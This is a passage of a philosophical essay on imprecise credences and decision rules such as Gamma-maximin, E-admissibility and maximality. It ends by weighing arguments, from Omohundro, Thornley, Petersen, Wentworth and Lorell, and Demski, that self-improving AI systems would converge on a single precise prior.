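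This is a fair objection to anyone who adopts the rule as a form of prudence. It doesn't show that the agent would want to change, because its own rule recommends opening drawer A both in advance and afterward.

Soares also imagines a tennis match that has already been played, where the agent knows that its credence that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1 but not which. Soares says the agent would refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of its choice, which is true if it considers only the two definite bets. If it can toss a coin to choose the player, it has an even chance of winning the bet whichever player won, so Gamma-maximin requires it to accept.

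The objection about self-modification came up in the discussion of Soares's argument. It has the same structure as the version of Elga's story in which a fair coin decides which bet the bookmaker offers. Each bet costs $0.50. One pays $1.10 if a strange coin lands heads, and the other pays $1.10 if it lands tails. The strange coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Before the fair coin is tossed, committing to accept whichever bet is offered has an expected value of $0.05. Once a bet is offered, its lowest expected value is −$0.06, so the agent would refuse it. The agent would therefore modify itself in advance to accept, if it could.

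A reply in the same discussion attributed the problem to updating, arguing that an updateless agent would plan to accept, would do so, and would have no reason to modify itself. The critic answered that an updateless worst-case agent is then just a Bayesian, since only agents that update are reluctant to bet on unknown odds.

The defender's counterexample has three possible worlds. In one the agent will get only the bet on heads, in another only the bet on tails, and in the third the world splits into two copies and each gets a different bet. The agent can work out which world it is in before it chooses a plan. It then refuses the bet in the first two worlds, because the lowest expected value is −$0.06, and accepts in the third, where the bets in the two copies hedge each other. A precise agent with a fixed credence in heads would not refuse both bets, because it refuses the heads bet only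 if its credence is below about 0.45 and the tails bet only if its credence is above about 0.55.

Both sides are partly right. A precise agent could match the updateless one if it treated the offer as evidence, with a credence of 0.4 in heads when only the heads bet is available and 0.6 when only the tails bet is. As with the offers to buy and sell tickets, that prior amounts to a suspicion the imprecise agent has no evidence for. But the updateless agent refuses these bets only because it settles which world it is in before it plans. If it planned while giving equal probability to the first two worlds, it would accept both bets, for the same reason as with the fair coin. Whether it still looks imprecise therefore depends on how much it works out before choosing its plan, which the updateless approach doesn't specify.

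### When later reasoning deserves more trust

One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked why an agent should follow its earlier self's plan at all. In a variant of their own example, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two games it is playing. In the first game, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if tails shows, and if heads shows it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the first game and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side that shows earns 1 and 0.3, so a worst-case agent plans to say "tails". But once heads shows, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1 and saying "tails" may earn nothing, so the reader thought "heads" was plainly the better choice.

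Kosoy replied that one can ask the same question about ordinary Bayesian updating. Priors are subjective, so a precise agent also needs some reason to let its earlier prior govern its present opinions. An agent needs dynamic consistency if its earlier self can enforce its judgments, or wants its descendants to act optimally from its own point of view. Dynamic consistency also suits learning theory, which evaluates an algorithm from the standpoint of the prior.

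But Kosoy adds that an earlier self may have reason to trust later reasoning more than its own. For example, when an agent can run computations and learn from their results, its beliefs about the outside world may change in ways that the usual rule doesn't allow. The usual rule applies again if the agent counts those results as evidence.

Suppose that in the painted coin case, after learning that X and H agree, the agent thinks harder about its old evidence and sees that p, the probability of H, could never reasonably have been above 0.3. By this improved opinion, its plan to buy on both branches is still worth 0.1, but declining after agreement and buying after disagreement is worth ½(0.6 − p), which is now at least 0.15. If the agent sticks to its original plan, it buys the ticket and does worse by its own better judgment. A precise successor with a fixed prior of 0.5 would make the same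 mistake unless its builder had left it some way to revise that prior by thinking.

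## Would becoming precise be a justified change of opinion?

An agent that lowers its credence in H after thinking harder about old evidence has a reason to hold the new opinion. If an agent instead adopts a prior of 0.5 because that prior suits the bets it expects, it has a reason to act on 0.5 but not yet a reason to believe that H is as likely as not. If it rewrites its credences anyway, it will sincerely hold an opinion that it reached by calculating payoffs. Philosophers disagree about whether that could be rational.

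### Levi on changing one's mind

Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, set out his theory of inquiry in a 1974 paper on indeterminate probabilities and in his 1980 book *The Enterprise of Knowledge*. He divides an agent's opinions into two parts. One is a body K of full beliefs, propositions whose falsehood the agent does not treat as a serious possibility. The other is a confirmational commitment, a rule C that assigns a credal set to every body of full beliefs the agent might come to have. The agent's present credal set is C(K). If it adds a proposition e to its full beliefs, its new credal set has to be

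C(K + e) = { p(· | e) : p in C(K) },

which means that it conditions every function in the old set on e.

An agent changes its full beliefs by expansion, which adds beliefs, and contraction, which gives some up. Some expansions are routine, as when the agent trusts a thermometer. In others, it deliberates about which answer to a question to accept, weighing the information each answer would give it against the risk of error. It contracts when it finds that its beliefs conflict, or when a rival theory deserves consideration but its present beliefs rule that theory out. Levi treats deliberate changes as decisions, which an agent can make well or badly. But the agent has to judge them by the aims of inquiry, which don't include making money.

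If an agent with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in H adopts a prior of 0.8 without learning anything, K stays the same and C changes, which affects every opinion the agent would form later. Suppose the agent can run independent tests that are right 80% of the time whether or not H is true, and that it will stop testing once every probability for H in its set is above 0.95.

| Positive results in a row | Credence if it keeps [0.1, 0.8] | If it adopted 0.45 | If it adopted 0.8 |
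|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.31 to 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.88 to above 0.99 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.97 to above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The imprecise agent needs four positive results before it stops inquiring, but an agent that has adopted 0.8 needs only two. The second agent would stop early because of a number it chose for convenience, so picking a prior prejudges a question that inquiry has left open.

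Levi distinguishes an agent that can't identify its exact credence from one that has no exact credence. The first would become precise by learning about itself. The second has looked at the evidence and suspended judgment between several probability functions, so it has no exact credence to discover. Levi calls its credences indeterminate, not imprecise. On his view, it also wouldn't be guessing at a correct credence if it became precise, because judgments of probability are neither true nor false. The functions in its set are those it hasn't ruled out for calculating expected utility.

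Levi allows an agent's confirmational commitment to change, and he rejects confirmational tenacity, the demand that it never change. The clearest occasion for a change is a disagreement. If one inquirer has a credence of 0.2 in H and another, whom the first has reason to take seriously, has 0.7, neither can settle the matter by appealing to their own prior. Levi would have both of them move to a less precise state, a set that includes the two opinions and the weighted averages between them, and then inquire further. To narrow the set again, they would need a reason that bears on the question they disagreed about, and the convenience of having one prior doesn't.

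On Levi's view, an imprecise agent doesn't have to justify having the interval [0.1, 0.8] rather than [0.15, 0.75]. He follows the pragmatist Charles Peirce in holding that an inquirer has to justify changes to its opinions but not the opinions it already has. The same principle protects an agent that was precise from the start. Levi worked out when an agent should add a full belief in far more detail than when it should strengthen a confirmational commitment, so his theory shows that convenience is a bad reason for becoming precise more clearly than it shows what a good reason would be.

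### What accuracy says about arbitrary changes

Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, argue for nearly the reverse of Levi's conclusion. They ask whether an agent that cares only about accuracy could change its credences without new evidence. In their terms, an agent "contracts" if it moves from a credal set to a single member of that set, and "dilates" if it moves from a single probability function to a set containing it. Unlike dilation in the painted coin case, this kind involves no learning. They argue that contracting is permissible but dilating never is.

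The usual way to assess accuracy is with a scoring rule, which penalizes a credence for its distance from the truth. If the penalty is the squared distance, an agent with a credence of 0.4 in rain expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 from keeping it, and 0.25 from moving to 0.5. The agent expects a higher penalty from every other exact credence too, so it has no reason to move.

This argument fails for sets of credences. If a set gets a single number as its score, then under some plausible constraints there is, for every precise credence, an imprecise one that is equally accurate however the world turns out. If a set instead gets a score for each of its members, and counts as less accurate than a rival only if all its members are, then it is never less or more accurate than a precise credence it contains. Builes and colleagues give the example of Delia, who would enjoy believing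 in intelligent life on other planets but whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1. She sees no loss of accuracy in moving from 0.1 to [0, 1], or then from [0, 1] to 0.9, so she ends up at 0.9 without having learned anything. By the same reasoning, accuracy couldn't require someone who knows that a coin is fair to have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

Builes and colleagues replace scores with educated guesses. The agent must choose one of several answers to a question, and it does well if its answer is true. It may give any answer unless it considers another one more probable. An agent with a set of credence functions considers one answer more probable than another only if every function in the set assigns the first a higher probability. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain has to guess either "it will rain" or "this fair coin will land heads". She may guess only heads. If she widens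 her credence to [0.3, 0.7], she may guess either, but by her present credence the answer this adds is less likely to be true.

They prove that this holds in general. A set of probability functions licenses every guess that any of its members licenses, because a member's favorite answer can't be one that every member ranks below some alternative. The set also always licenses some extra guess, though this may appear only when the agent must choose between H and a coin of a suitable bias. If the precise agent has credence 0.45 in H, it must guess H over heads on a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, whereas an agent with the set [0.1, 0.8] is allowed to guess heads. A precise agent that wants true answers therefore has nothing to gain from dilating, and may lose.

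Suppose an agent with the set considers moving to a member p. Accuracy would forbid the move only if the agent expected the set to do better than p on some question, which requires the set to do better in expectation according to every member. But p is a member, and according to p, the extra guesses do not improve the expected result on any question. So the agent may contract to p or to any other function in the set. This argument has the same form as the earlier one that E-admissibility permits an agent to adopt any of its priors, with true guesses in place of utility.

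Builes and colleagues compare the two agents to friends planning an evening. Picky likes cereal, baseball and little else, while Anything-Goes is happy with whatever happens. Anything-Goes can let Picky decide, but Picky can't safely leave the choice to Anything-Goes.

### Is an imprecise credence an opinion or the lack of one?

Whether the comparison with Anything-Goes, who has no preference about the evening, is apt depends on what an imprecise credence is. For Builes and colleagues, it consists of missing comparisons of probability. An agent with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in H hasn't decided whether H is more probable than a fair coin's landing heads, so it has no opinion that a contraction would contradict. On Levi's view, the agent has judged that the evidence doesn't warrant a verdict, so it objects to letting anyone decide yet.

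Builes and colleagues consider this possibility and reply that even if an imprecise credence expresses a commitment about the poor state of the evidence, it isn't clear how that commitment could make an exact 0.5 look less accurate. They are probably right, but Levi's complaint is that the exact credence lacks support. A credence can lack support even if, as far as the agent can tell, it is as accurate as its rivals. Someone who thinks that every norm of belief must derive from accuracy will dismiss this complaint, but Levi never accepted that premise.

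Their own view blocks only the first step of Delia's route, from 0.1 to [0, 1]. If she had started at [0, 1], she could still have moved to 0.9 because she would enjoy it. They acknowledge that many people will find this hard to accept. In its defense, they describe a "superbaby" that arrives in the world with no evidence, not even about whether its senses are reliable. If it may contract to a fairly high credence that its senses are reliable, it can start learning from experience, and otherwise it may be stuck. The same permission would let it contract to a low credence and become a skeptic.

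Some agents do have a practical reason not to contract. Builes and colleagues imagine a choice between restaurant C, which is certainly very good, and restaurants A and B, one of which is amazing and the other terrible. Suppose an amazing meal is worth 100, a terrible one 50 and the meal at C 78, and that the agent's credence that A is the amazing one is [0.4, 0.6].

| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Value at exactly 0.6 |
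|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Under E-admissibility the agent could already have gone to A, so contracting to 0.6 doesn't permit any new choice. A Gamma-maximin agent goes to C, but if it contracts to 0.6 it will go to A, whose lowest value it currently puts at 70. Such an agent can agree that contracting wouldn't make it less accurate and still refuse, because it dislikes what it would do afterward. Builes and colleagues would rather give up rules like Gamma-maximin than accept that a change in credences could make an agent no less accurate but guide it worse.

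### Identifying with one credence at a time

Sarah Moss, who found the counterexample to betting at the midpoint, offers a way to act on an exact credence without acquiring it. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) sets out and develops her view. Moss says that whenever an agent with an imprecise credence acts, it must identify with one exact credence in its range and do what that credence recommends. Later it may identify with another, even if it has learned nothing in between.

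In Moss's example, your elderly mother will live either with you or with your sister in a distant city. You can't tell where she would be happier, but you conclude that it would probably be with you. A friend offers you 5,000 air miles for five bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the bus. The next morning you change your mind and think she would be happier with your sister. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you will need the miles for visits. If you had made both trades, you would have gained a ticket. Moss thinks you were rational both times, because people change their minds like this and there is nothing wrong with it.

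Moss's view doesn't directly forbid an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets. Moss thinks refusing both is usually irrational because people can't switch credences quickly or without effort, and nobody can rationally identify with a credence they can't reach at the time. An agent that can edit itself might switch credences easily between the two offers, and then Moss's rule would permit whatever E-admissibility permits. To be protected against refusing both bets, the agent would have to make switching hard for itself.

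Lennertz argues that identifying with a credence of 0.7 in H amounts to accepting that the probability of H is 0.7. Following Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen, he uses "accepting" to mean treating something as given in a particular piece of reasoning. For the purposes of the defense, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Someone planning a building may accept that each subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range. Unlike belief, which aims at truth, normally isn't under direct control and stays the same across contexts, acceptance responds to practical reasons, is partly voluntary and can change with the context. What an agent accepts for one purpose also need not fit with what it accepts for another.

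On this account, convenience is a good reason for acting like a precise agent. Lennertz quotes Joyce, who says of similar strategies that "the underlying credences do not change". But an agent that rewrites itself may go beyond acceptance. The lawyer can stop assuming her client is innocent when she goes home, but if an agent commits to using 0.7 for all its decisions and removes its ability to set the number aside, it is hard to say what makes this an assumption and not an opinion. Lennertz raises a similar worry about any rule that requires an agent always to act on the same credence. It would still count as an assumption if the agent kept some trace of the wider set, such as a readiness to say that the evidence also allows 0.3, or to go back to the set when a new kind of decision comes up.

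### Choosing a raincoat

Elga objected to letting an agent's choices narrow its credences because refusing a bet is no evidence about H. Suppose your credence in rain is [0.1, 0.8], carrying a raincoat lowers your utility by 1, and getting caught in the rain without it lowers it by 4. Carrying the coat is better if the probability of rain is above 0.25. If choosing narrowed your credences, taking the coat would leave you at [0.25, 0.8] and going without it would leave you at [0.1, 0.25]. Your credence in rain would then depend on whether you took the coat, even though your evidence about the weather was the same either way.

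An agent that deliberately rewrites its credences doesn't make quite this mistake. It needn't treat its choice as evidence about H, and it can admit that it chose 0.7 for practical reasons. But the objection applies again once the change is complete. If someone asks the new agent why it is 70% confident of rain, it can cite only evidence that was equally compatible with 30%, and the fact that it once decided to be 70% confident. That answer is no better than pointing to the raincoat. The objection doesn't apply if the agent merely accepts 0.7 for the purpose of choosing, because a working assumption isn't a claim about the weather.

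Elga can't easily press the objection against every change of this sort. He holds that perfectly rational agents always have exact credences, so he must think an imprecise agent has something to correct. If its evidence never singles out a number, it can correct this only by settling on one that the evidence doesn't require. He could reply that repairing a defective state is different from adjusting a sound one whenever a bet comes along. This distinction seems fair, and it would make a single deliberate change to a precise credence easier to excuse than a habit of narrowing with every choice. But the reply will persuade only those who already think imprecise credences are a defect.

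### Should the agent trust the self it would become?

An agent that plans to make itself precise can foresee its later opinion, or at least the range from which it will come. For such cases, van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, proposes General Reflection, a principle that requires an agent's current opinion about an event to lie in the range spanned by the opinions it thinks it may later have. His example is a weather forecaster who at 6 p.m. announces a 50% chance of rain, although his procedures guarantee that his 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. We can see, without offering him any bets, that something is wrong with the way he forms his forecasts.

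The principle applies to imprecise opinions too. Suppose an agent with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] has settled that it will have a prior of 0.7 tomorrow. The only opinion it may come to have is 0.7, but its present opinion isn't confined to that value. It is like a forecaster who says "between 10% and 80%" tonight but knows he will say 70% in the morning whatever the instruments show. An agent that always replaces its set of priors with the least favorable one for the decisions ahead has the same problem, because it can work out that prior in advance.

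The agent passes if it leaves its choice open, for example by planning to draw its prior by lottery from the whole interval between 0.1 and 0.8. Its possible later opinions then span exactly its present range. Van Fraassen allows, in principle, some freedom in choosing one's opinions, and he doesn't require rational agents to revise their credences only by conditioning on evidence. He describes an old-fashioned forecaster whose policy lets him boldly drop some of the possibilities he had left open. The policy is defective only if there is a particular possibility that the forecaster now leaves open but is bound to drop eventually, whatever he observes.

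Yet an agent has little reason to trust a number because it came out of a lottery. Molinari's *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (2024) discusses stricter principles that illustrate this. Identity Reflection requires that, on the supposition that your later credal set Q will be Γ, your present set conditional on that supposition, Π(· | Q = Γ), should also be Γ. Each set must therefore contain the other.

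- Subset Reflection requires Π(· | Q = Γ) ⊆ Γ, so that you now make every judgment that your later self will make.
- Superset Reflection requires Π(· | Q = Γ) ⊇ Γ, so that you now make no judgment that your later self will lack.

Molinari shows that an agent certain to update by conditioning on evidence satisfies both, even if the evidence widens its credences. An agent that expects the lottery to give it a credence of 0.7 satisfies only Superset Reflection. The draw has nothing to do with H, so on the supposition that it yields 0.7, the agent's credence in H is still [0.1, 0.8], which includes 0.7. Its later self will keep every judgment it now makes, but will add others that it now has no reason to share, such as that H is more probable than a fair coin's landing heads. Arbitrarily widening a precise credence has the opposite effect, because the later self loses judgments and adds none.

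The agent might still prefer the choices its later self would make. The coin-tosser facing Elga's bets has reason to want a successor with a prior of 0.5. It can want that successor to place its bets without agreeing with the successor's credence in H, much as a committee might let one member cast its vote to avoid a deadlock.

Van Fraassen would say that an agent with epistemic integrity can respond in two ways when it foresees holding an opinion it can't endorse. It can commit to not forming that opinion, or it can decline to count the later state as its own opinion, as we do with words spoken under hypnosis. Building a separate successor fits the second description well, because the builder's opinion of H doesn't change and it can treat the successor's 0.7 as a setting it chose. Ulysses, too, had himself tied to the mast so that his later judgment wouldn't steer the ship, which is closer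 to committing to a plan than to changing one's mind.

Van Fraassen discusses a case of changing one's opinions for gain, in which a superior being gives eternal bliss only to those who are certain that pigs can fly. He regards acquiring that certainty as an abdication from reason, though an understandable one. He also says that managing one's opinions rationally isn't an overriding duty in daily life, so an agent may decide that a sure gain is worth an unjustified opinion. It should then recognize the opinion as unjustified, which will be difficult later if the change includes deleting its original set of credences. In the kind of disagreement that concerned Levi, an agent left with only the 0.7 would defend it as if it were based on evidence. If Builes and colleagues are right, accuracy would also give the agent a reason not to return to imprecise credences.

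## Would self-improving AI systems converge on a single prior?

An agent might make its credences precise because precise ones lead to better outcomes, even if it could not justify the opinion it ended up with. Some AI researchers argue that any capable system that improves itself will eventually maximize expected utility, because every other way of choosing wastes something. On that view, such systems would have imprecise credences only temporarily.

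### Removing vulnerabilities

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. He started from vulnerabilities such as circular preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each swap and lead it around the loop until its money runs out. A system that can inspect itself has reason to remove such loops. Omohundro thought that a system with no vulnerabilities left would be the expected-utility maximizer that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls tendencies of this kind drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

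*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness, the von Neumann and Morgenstern axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent can violate this axiom without having any preference loops. Suppose an agent has a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in H and could own a sure 0.40, a sure 0.50, or a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. It prefers 0.50 to 0.40. The ticket is worth anything from 0.1 to 0.8, so if the agent prefers one option to another only when every probability in its set agrees, as maximality suggests, it has no preference between the ticket and either sum. These preferences contain no loop to exploit, but no utility scale fits them, because the ticket would have to tie with both 0.40 and 0.50.

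Even if an agent's preferences were complete, their theorem would not give it a prior, because the theorem takes the probabilities of outcomes as given. An agent with no exact credence in H could still rank every gamble on dice and roulette wheels perfectly. Leonard Savage's theorem does construct a probability function from an agent's preferences, but it also assumes completeness. And an agent that could be exploited will not necessarily become a maximizer. *AI prediction case study 5* makes this objection to Omohundro and adds that real agents can only approximate the ideal.

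### The complete class theorem

A better argument for a prior comes from Wald's complete class theorem, which Pettigrew and colleagues adapted for maximality. In its simplest version, there are finitely many states of the world, every plan has a definite utility in each state, and the agent can randomize over a finite list of plans. One plan dominates another if it does better in at least one state and worse in none. By the theorem, a plan is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

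If a plan is best under such a prior, nothing can dominate it, because a dominating plan would have a higher expected utility under that prior. To see why the converse holds, plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. In Elga's bets, with the payoff if H first, taking A alone is (−10, 15), taking both is (5, 5), taking B alone is (15, −10), and refusing both is (0, 0). Randomizing between plans adds all the points in between. The undominated plans lie on the upper-right edge of this shape. At each of them, a straight line can touch the edge without cutting through the shape, and the slope of that line gives the prior. The edge from "A alone" to "both" corresponds to a probability of 0.4 for H, and the edge from "both" to "B alone" to 0.6. Refusing both is a corner on the lower-left side. Taking both pays more in each state, so refusing both is not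 best under any prior.

With infinitely many plans or states, some undominated plans are best only for a limit of such priors. Suppose the ticket on H is offered at a random price between 0 and 1. Every plan that ever buys loses money if H is false, so no plan dominates never buying. But an agent with any positive credence in H would buy at a low enough price, so never buying is best only for a credence of 0, the limit of smaller and smaller positive credences.

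Thornley objects that this theorem, too, assumes complete preferences. The objection is a good one if the agent can't rank the outcomes themselves, such as keeping a Fabergé egg or recovering a lost wedding album. Weirich represents such agents by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. He permits any act that some pair ranks best, and thinks no consideration supports a stricter requirement. But the agents in Elga's story care only about money, and they can rank every outcome in every state. They are imprecise only about which state is actual, so the theorem applies to them.

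The theorem does not guarantee, however, that the prior under which an undominated plan is best belongs to the agent's set. An agent with a credence of [0.7, 0.8] in H that took bet A alone would follow an undominated plan, although that plan has an expected loss of at least $2.50 under every prior in its set. The theorem also gives no reason to choose one undominated plan over another. And an agent can follow a plan that is best under some prior without having that prior. A Gamma-maximin agent that commits itself in advance looks precise from the outside over the decisions it planned for, because it carries out a plan that is best under its least favorable prior. If the offers changed, though, it would plan for a different prior.

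### Profiting from a fuller ranking

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason of their own to complete them. Wentworth had earlier thought that a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto, could avoid exploitation forever without becoming a single maximizer. Soares persuaded him that the members would do better by making a contract with each other.

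In one example, two people share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They never trade mushroom for anchovy, because John vetoes it, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David vetoes it, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up that veto before the offers start, both can expect a better pizza.

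The two friends correspond to the probabilities in a credal set, and the pizzas correspond to the sure 0.40, the sure 0.50 and the ticket on H. Suppose the agent swaps only when every probability in its set favors the swap. Half the time it starts with 0.40 and someone offers it the ticket. The other half, it starts with the ticket and someone offers it 0.50.

| Plan | Expected value if H has probability p | At 0.1 | At 0.8 | Credences that recommend it |
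|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0.20 + 0.5p | 0.25 | 0.60 | none |
| Accept both swaps | 0.25 + 0.5p | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Take the ticket, never sell it | p | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.5 and above |
| Keep the 0.40, sell the ticket | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 and below |

Accepting both swaps is worth 0.05 more than refusing both, whatever p is. The agent is just as likely to end up with the ticket, but when it doesn't, it has 0.50 instead of 0.40.

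If the two situations are not equally likely, accepting both swaps may not be better under every probability in the agent's set. Suppose the agent starts with 0.40 only a quarter of the time. Accepting both swaps is then worth 0.375 + 0.25p, and refusing both is worth 0.10 + 0.75p, which is more if p is above 0.55. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. The agent commits to taking the ticket whenever it starts with 0.40, and draws a lot that gives a one-in-three chance that it will sell the ticket for 0.50 whenever it starts with the ticket. Its chance of ending up with the ticket is still three quarters, and its expected gain is 0.025 under every probability. After the draw, it acts like an agent with a credence between 0.4 and 0.5 if it is committed to selling, and like one with a credence of 0.5 or more if it is not.

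They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but can't rank some third option against either, as with the two sums and the ticket. An agent with such preferences always has something left to gain, and they conclude that only a utility maximizer's preferences are stable once an agent can make commitments.

As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the argument works only if all the members agree about which offers are coming. This assumption is mild for two friends but strong for a credal set. If the agent's credence that it will start with 0.40 ranges from ¼ to ¾, independently of its credence in H, no contract of this kind is better under every member. If the range is centered on ½, such a contract exists only when the credence stays strictly between 3/7 and 4/7. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members who disagree about the offers could use bets or insurance, but they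 don't work this out.

Their agent is also oddly inconsistent, because it ignores later offers when it decides on a swap but thinks ahead when it makes the contract. They reply that this fits a system whose preferences a designer or a training process has tuned in advance. If so, we learn less from the argument about what an imprecise agent would do to itself than about what someone else would do to it.

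### Avoiding losses without a full ranking

Thornley grants that an agent with incomplete preferences can do badly. Suppose the agent owns the sure 0.50. It may swap this for the ticket, since it can't rank the two, and then swap the ticket for 0.40. It has then lost a certain 0.10 to whoever arranged the swaps. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. Thornley therefore gives the agent a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up 0.50 for the ticket, it would refuse to swap the ticket for 0.40. He proves that this policy never makes the agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backward from them. The policy also protects the agent from every sequence of this kind.

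Thornley's policy doesn't help with the swaps in the table, however, because there the agent meets only one offer. If it starts with 0.40 and declines the ticket, it has never turned down 0.50. The agent gains by coordinating its choices across two situations, only one of which will arise, and this matters mainly to a system that meets many such offers.

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that also covers this case. He builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), in which Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who defended maximality) holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans its preferences now permit and picks any that was not worse, at an earlier point, than another of those plans. Because a plan covers what to do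 after each chance event, the rule excludes "refuse both swaps" in the table and permits the other three plans. Petersen proves that agents following the rule never pursue a plan strictly worse than another they could have followed, whether they reconsider as they go or reason backward from the end. His proofs assume precise beliefs and incomplete values, so they don't directly cover credal sets.

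Wentworth and Petersen debated at length whether such an agent's preferences stay incomplete. Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the completion has only moved to time zero. The table supports his objection, since each of the three permitted plans is one that an agent with some exact credence would follow. Petersen answered that what an agent happens to choose differs from what its preferences require. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking toward the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay, and given the same choice again, it might go to the water.

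Both points hold. Someone who knows a system's plan can treat it as precise when predicting its choices in decisions it has foreseen, but not when predicting its choices among new options that the plan doesn't cover. Petersen tries to show that some freedom also survives surprises. He groups options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class and none across classes, and proves that the agent always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. But the proof assumes that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. This fails for credal sets, since our agent can compare a sure 0.40 with a sure 0.90, and a sure 0.90 with the ticket, but not a sure 0.40 with the ticket. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that an imprecise agent keeps this freedom as it meets one unexpected price after another. If the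 agent avoids dominated choices, its conduct can narrow until it matches a single credence in H.

### Would the system keep its prior?

A precise agent regards its own prior as the best one to act on, which suggests that a system that reached a single prior would keep it. The AI researcher Abram Demski (2021), in *Reflective Bayesianism*, thinks this holds only in a limited sense. If an agent has spelled out another probability distribution in full and thinks it better than its own, it should already have switched. But an agent can believe that a computation would give a better answer than its own credences without knowing what that answer would be. For example, a system might have a credence of ¼ that the smallest prime factor of a 300-digit number ends in 3, and still prefer to adopt whatever a factoring program would report. It would then change its opinion through thinking rather than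 observation.

The earlier proof that each prior ranks itself best assumed that no alternative prior reflected information the agent lacked. The argument that an updateless agent never gains from a successor similarly assumes that the agent has already evaluated every plan. Demski notes that an agent with limited computing power may not know what it will do, and might prefer to commit to a decent choice now rather than face an uncertain one later.

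A prior can also fail in a way that the agent could foresee. In Demski's example, an agent watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. A surplus of 10 heads or 10 tails is common after 100 tosses, and it would make the agent about a thousand times as confident in one false hypothesis as in the other. The agent's confidence will keep swinging between the two for as long as it watches. Demski points out that the agent would do better to settle at even odds or to add the fair coin to its hypotheses, and neither change is an ordinary update.

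A system that improves by thinking longer is unlikely to settle permanently on one prior. It might settle on a procedure for revising its opinions, and Demski's argument does not require those opinions to be precise.

### The system's choice, exploitation and selection

A system might become precise because it chooses to, because others exploit it until it does, or because designers select systems that are already precise. The arguments above are often treated as one, but they support these three routes to different degrees.

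The evidence on whether a system would choose to make itself precise consists of proofs about ideal agents. E-admissibility and maximality permit an agent to do so, a Gamma-maximin agent must sometimes ensure that it will act as a precise agent would, and Wentworth and Lorell describe a gain from commitment. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which an AI system chooses its own decision rule or its successor's. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built this year kept the rule its programmers gave it.

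Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends coherence arguments by treating them as a force acting on AI systems. If they do act as a force, the push toward precise credences weakens as a system approaches precision, because careless picking does very little harm when the range of credences is narrow. A system that has to use resources to redesign itself might reasonably stop well before narrowing that range to a single number.

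Exploitation is a weaker pressure than it first seems, because someone has to profit from it. Nobody profits when an agent refuses both of Elga's bets. The bookmaker would have lost $5 if the agent had accepted them, so he has no reason to offer them. The swaps from 0.50 to the ticket to 0.40 do enrich whoever arranges them, but only if the agent carelessly accepts both. Real markets offer some evidence here. Wentworth and Lorell say that most economists deny that a single utility function could summarize most real markets, and they ask why, if so, nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts. Whether the gains are hard to collect or people are passing them up, incomplete preferences have lasted a long time in a competitive setting.

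Designers face fewer obstacles, since they can choose how a system behaves whether or not the system would choose that behavior itself. Omohundro moved in this direction in the Self-Aware Systems slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011). The slides state that full rationality takes too many resources, and describe a shaper who picks, from the systems that fit within limits of memory and time, the one that best serves the shaper's own goals. The shaper maximizes expected utility, but the system it picks may be a simple machine that does well enough. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that leading AI companies will prefer agents with constraints on what they do and limits on what they care about, at least until the companies are racing toward superintelligence or leaving AI research to AI systems. This is a forecast about companies, and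 it doesn't predict imprecision, since most of the constrained agents it describes still maximize a utility function defined over their actions.

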